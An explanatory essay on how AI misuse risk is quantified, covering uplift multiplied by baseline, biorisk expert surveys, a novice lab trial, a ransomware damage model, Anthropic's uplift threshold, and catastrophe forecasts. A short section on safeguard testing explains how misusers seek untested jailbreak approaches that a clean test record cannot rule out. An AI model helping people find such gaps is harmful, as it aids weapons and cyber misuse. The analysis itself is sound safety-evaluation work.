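A company that sets a capability threshold is guessing how much harm the capability would do. Since 2025, several groups have tried to put numbers on that guess. Most of them begin with uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that is due to an AI system. Uplift is a relative result, like Gryphon's comparisons between viruses, and becomes an absolute risk only when someone multiplies it by a baseline:

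**Risk with AI = risk without AI × uplift**

Any error in the baseline carries through to the risk estimate, so a baseline that is ten times too high gives an estimate that is ten times too high, however carefully someone has measured the uplift.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most direct attempt to estimate an absolute probability is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. (Large language models, or LLMs, are the type of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It also asked 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, who gave similar answers. Respondents then revised their forecasts under various assumptions about AI.

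| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are that developers keep their most advanced models proprietary and hard to misuse, and that major economies require makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the increase from AI.

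The 0.3% forecast is unconditional, so it already includes whatever AI progress each expert expected by 2028 and is not the risk in a world without AI. It is also the number with the least evidence behind it. Anyone who thinks Covid-19 came from a laboratory can count at least one such epidemic in the past century, a rate of about 1% a year, more than three times the median forecast. Someone who rejects both that theory and the similar one about the 1977 flu may count none, but by the rule of three, a century with none is consistent with any rate up to 3% a year.

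The answers also seem inconsistent. The median forecast was slightly lower for the scenario in which half of all non-experts can make influenza than for the one in which AI does well on a test, even though the first sounds far more dangerous. Perhaps the experts thought that an AI as good as top virologists could help with worse things than influenza. Or perhaps they raised their forecast to somewhere above 1% for any alarming scenario.

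One of the assumptions soon came true. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists on the test in April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. If the conditional forecast was right, the risk for 2028 was now 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed a different group of 77 people, their median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups may have differed, or the second may have given the test less weight. Either way, the first group's conditional forecasts poorly predicted what a later panel would believe once the condition was met.

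An outsider could repeat the survey but could not recalculate the 0.3%, because the respondents gave a final probability instead of multiplying stated inputs. Critics can therefore only offer a different number, whereas they could dispute a specific input, the infection rate, in Lipsitch and Inglesby's laboratory estimate.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

The second survey accompanied an experiment by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind involved in producing viruses. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

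Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI either cutting novices' chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, Active Site would have needed roughly 250 to 320 people in each group, depending on the statistical test.

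Some results suggested a benefit. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the group without AI. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with predictions that the 77 respondents had made beforehand. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

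| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists predicted the success rates least accurately, greatly overestimating how many novices would finish. But the ratio of their two medians is the closest to the actual ratio, though with only 17 virologists this may be luck. People can judge relative effects fairly well while being badly wrong about the baseline, or the reverse.

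After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable, because the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect and the AI models it used would soon be out of date.

Parry and colleagues also asked people how they would forecast the risk if a later trial found larger effects. The median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold increase in the success rate therefore raised the median forecast a little more than twofold, and a tenfold increase raised it about fourfold.

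These answers are consistent with a third of the 0.3% baseline growing in proportion to novices' skill while the other two-thirds stays the same. On that assumption, a fivefold uplift gives 0.7% and a tenfold uplift gives 1.2%. The fixed part could include laboratory accidents, which the question also counted, and attacks by people who are already experts. Nobody told the respondents to think this way, and the match may be a coincidence. But it shows why an AI model that makes novices five times as capable would not make the total risk five times as high, since it multiplies only the part of the risk that comes from novices.

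### Cyberattacks broken into steps

Criminals attack computers every day, so analysts of cybercrime have incidents to count. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from simple email fraud to espionage by governments. Nine of its 20 authors did the work at SaferAI, a group that specialises in AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general approach.

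Each model multiplies four numbers: how many groups carry out the attack, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. The team published its full calculation for one case, in which criminal groups of about ten people lock medium-sized companies' files and demand a ransom. The low and high values are meant to be the 5th and 95th percentiles of each input. The bottom row and the low and high chances of success come from multiplying the published values.

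| Input, without AI | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |
| Damage per success | $0.35 million | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$29,000** | **$102 million** | **$16 billion** |

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of nine steps, such as breaking in and taking control of other machines. Most of the steps have a 50% to 90% chance of success, but an attacker has to complete all of them. The team estimated each step's probability assuming the previous step had succeeded, which avoids the worst of the problem with Fouchier's safeguards, where one failure could defeat several at once.

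The extremes in the bottom row are far too wide to be a realistic range, since the inputs would rarely all be low or all be high together. The team combined the ranges using Monte Carlo sampling, as Gryphon did. With the AI models of late 2025, the resulting estimates of damage ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, still a factor of about 200.

The calculation is public, so readers can find its weak points. The estimate of ten groups starts from an assumed 700 partners of the main ransomware services. The team then multiplied this number by four fractions in turn, two of them assumed, to count only groups of the relevant size that used the relevant methods against the relevant victims.

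One of the three figures behind the number of attempts came from dividing a recorded number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10%, but the model then multiplies attempts by a success rate of 6.4% to get back to successful attacks. The records suggested about 35 successes a year for a ten-person group, while the model gives 13. For the baseline alone, using the recorded successes would have been simpler and probably more accurate, but the team needed separate figures for attempts and success rates to show which of them AI would change.

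Murray and colleagues checked their result against real-world data. Scaled up to all ransomware criminals, their baseline implies ransom payments of about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analytics company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The scaling depends on a guess that there are about 3,000 such criminals. Even so, nobody can check an estimate for engineered pandemics in a comparable way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident data, whereas estimates of biological uplift must rely mainly on structured expert judgement.

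### From a benchmark score to damage

The least certain step is estimating the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues asked experts how each input would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve problems up to a given difficulty in Cybench or BountyBench, two benchmarks with 40 hacking problems each. No data link scores on either benchmark to the success of real criminals. The team even used Cybench, whose problems involve codes and puzzles, to estimate the size of ransom payments, though they acknowledged that payments probably have little to do with the benchmark.

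For the ransomware case alone, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to simulate five invented experts.

In the one case that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacks, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times theirs. The human estimates also had flaws. One expert predicted that AI would reduce an input to a third of its baseline, apparently without noticing what the baseline was.

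In two of the nine models, using current AI lowered the total risk. The team attributed this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a statistical artefact. Some baseline ranges had a long upper tail, which raises the average. The simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetric ranges, so the average fell even where their best guess had hardly changed.

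*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that simulated experts are cheap and fast enough to produce thousands of estimates, and that other people can reproduce the results. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also found them promising, partly because so few human experts understand both AI and the relevant threat. But a simulated expert's agreement with human experts is evidence of accuracy only if the humans are accurate, and in this case nobody knows whether they are.

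The ransomware model also shows how small changes compound. With the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely values were 12 groups instead of 10, 215 attempts instead of 200, an 11% chance of success instead of 6.4%, and a little over $0.9 million in damage instead of $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives about $260 million a year, two and a half times the baseline. (The team's own simulation gives a most likely total of $103 million with AI. Beside the baseline of $102 million, this looks like no change, but the first number is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of best guesses, so they aren't comparable.)

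The ratio of two and a half does not depend on the number of groups in the baseline, provided that AI increases that number by the same proportion. The increase in dollars does depend on it, and is about $16 million a year with one group, $160 million with ten and over $600 million with 40. A software company may need only the ratios to decide which attacks to defend against first, but a regulator with a limit on expected damage needs the dollar figures.

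Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact figures for decisions. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the project, one reply conceded that relying on two benchmarks was "probably the main limitation" and said the team was adding other evidence, such as more sophisticated tests and transcripts of AI models at work. The same reply defended the step-by-step structure on the grounds that if experts gave only a final distribution of risk, nobody could see why they disagreed. The ransomware model supports this defence, since a single figure for total damage would hide the problem with the number of attempts.

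The models are a better guide to routine crime than to catastrophe. Expected yearly loss is a useful measure for attacks that happen thousands of times, but Murray and colleagues acknowledged that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by researchers at GovAI, examines one such risk, that AI could help attackers create self-spreading, data-destroying programs like WannaCry and NotPetya. It also says that few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities would lead to harm.

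### Anthropic's limit of 2.8

In 2025, Anthropic used an uplift trial to help make a decision before releasing Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), there were two groups of eight to ten people. One had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. The institute found no such trial at the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

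*Claude 4*, an online primer on the model, reports average scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. The ratio of the two scores, called the uplift, is about 2.5. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was 2.8. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.7.

Claude Opus 4 was therefore under the limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. It applied them as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Caution was justified, because the trial was too small to show which side of the limit the model was on. If both averages were off by 13 points, the true uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once, but on any usual reading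 of "plus or minus", the likely range includes the limit of 2.8.

The uplift depends as much on the control group's score as on the AI group's. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same AI score would have put the uplift above the limit. A higher control score lowers the uplift, and because nobody can score more than 100%, no model can exceed an uplift of 2.8 once the control group scores 36% or more. If ordinary web searches improved enough to raise the control group's score to that level, even an AI model that produced perfect plans would pass.

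The uplift of 2.5 is also for written plans, not laboratory work. Active Site's trial used models from around the same time and found no clear benefit in the laboratory. The two results may not conflict, since the trial's confidence interval just includes an uplift of 2.5. But an AI model can plausibly help people write about a task much more than it helps them do it.

Even a perfect measurement would leave the baseline risk uncertain. In the second epidemic survey, the middle half of respondents put the yearly risk between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. The table shows Anthropic's limit applied to both ends of that range, assuming 100,000 deaths per epidemic and, generously, that the whole risk grows with uplift.

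| | Low baseline | High baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk before uplift | 0.005% | 1% |
| Yearly risk at 2.8 times | 0.014% | 2.8% |
| Extra expected deaths per year | 9 | 1,800 |

A company that applies the same multiple in both cases accepts 200 times as much additional harm in the second. Outsiders who know the multiple can tell how much risk the company tolerates only if they also know which baseline it had in mind.

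Outsiders can redo the division, but they cannot repeat the trial without an unrestricted model, the marking scheme and new participants. This limit is partly unavoidable, because publishing a detailed marking scheme for weapons plans could itself be dangerous. An independent body with secure access could repeat the trial without publishing the materials.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose a "very low" risk from misalignment. Comparing a new model with one already assessed is quicker than a new trial and makes sense if the first assessment was sound. But any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, and outsiders cannot calculate expected harm from "very low" because it is not a number.

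### What a clean test record can rule out

Developers also test whether a model's safeguards hold when people ask for dangerous help. If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and gets no harmful results, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the rate of harmful results. At that limit, a million attempts would still produce about 1,000 harmful results. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests with no harmful results.

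The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are 30 basic requests, each reworded 100 times, a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests count as only 30, and the upper limit rises to about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If one real attempt in 100 used an approach that the testers never thought of, and that approach worked half the time, the true rate would be 0.5%, or 5,000 harmful results per million attempts. That is five times the calculated upper limit, and running more of the same tests would not reveal it. People who want to misuse a model look for such gaps, so their attempts are unlikely to resemble a random sample of what testers have tried.

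Turning the test result into a yearly risk would also require the number of malicious attempts and the chance that a harmful answer leads to a successful attack, neither of which is in the test records.

### Forecasts of larger disasters

The broadest estimates from 2026 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June. The panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimate depended on how fast AI advances before 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

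| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than 12. A tenth of humanity is over 800 million people, so even the lowest figure in the table implies about 650,000 expected deaths.

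The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's median was 35%. If such an event were to happen, the experts gave a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031, which implies an overall probability of around 16% by that date. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

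No AI catastrophe has happened, so these forecasts have no historical baseline. The slow scenario serves as the baseline instead, and its 0.08% rests entirely on judgement. Outsiders cannot rerun the reasoning, though the institute publishes an analysis of the experts' explanations. The experts disagreed mainly about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of the population, a question that accident records cannot settle.

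A single cutoff also hides differences in severity. An event that killed 5% of the world's population would not count as a catastrophe in the table, and in the question about smaller disasters, an event that killed 51 people would count the same as one that killed a million. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids this by asking 272 experts to spread their probabilities across several levels of harm for each type of risk over five years.

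One set of the panel's forecasts does start from a measured baseline. In 2025, people in the United States told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The rapid-progress forecast is about 52% higher, a much smaller relative increase than those for global catastrophe, but the difference can be stated directly in dollars, as $24 billion a year. For 2026, the experts forecast $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, so the FBI's total for that year will provide an early check.
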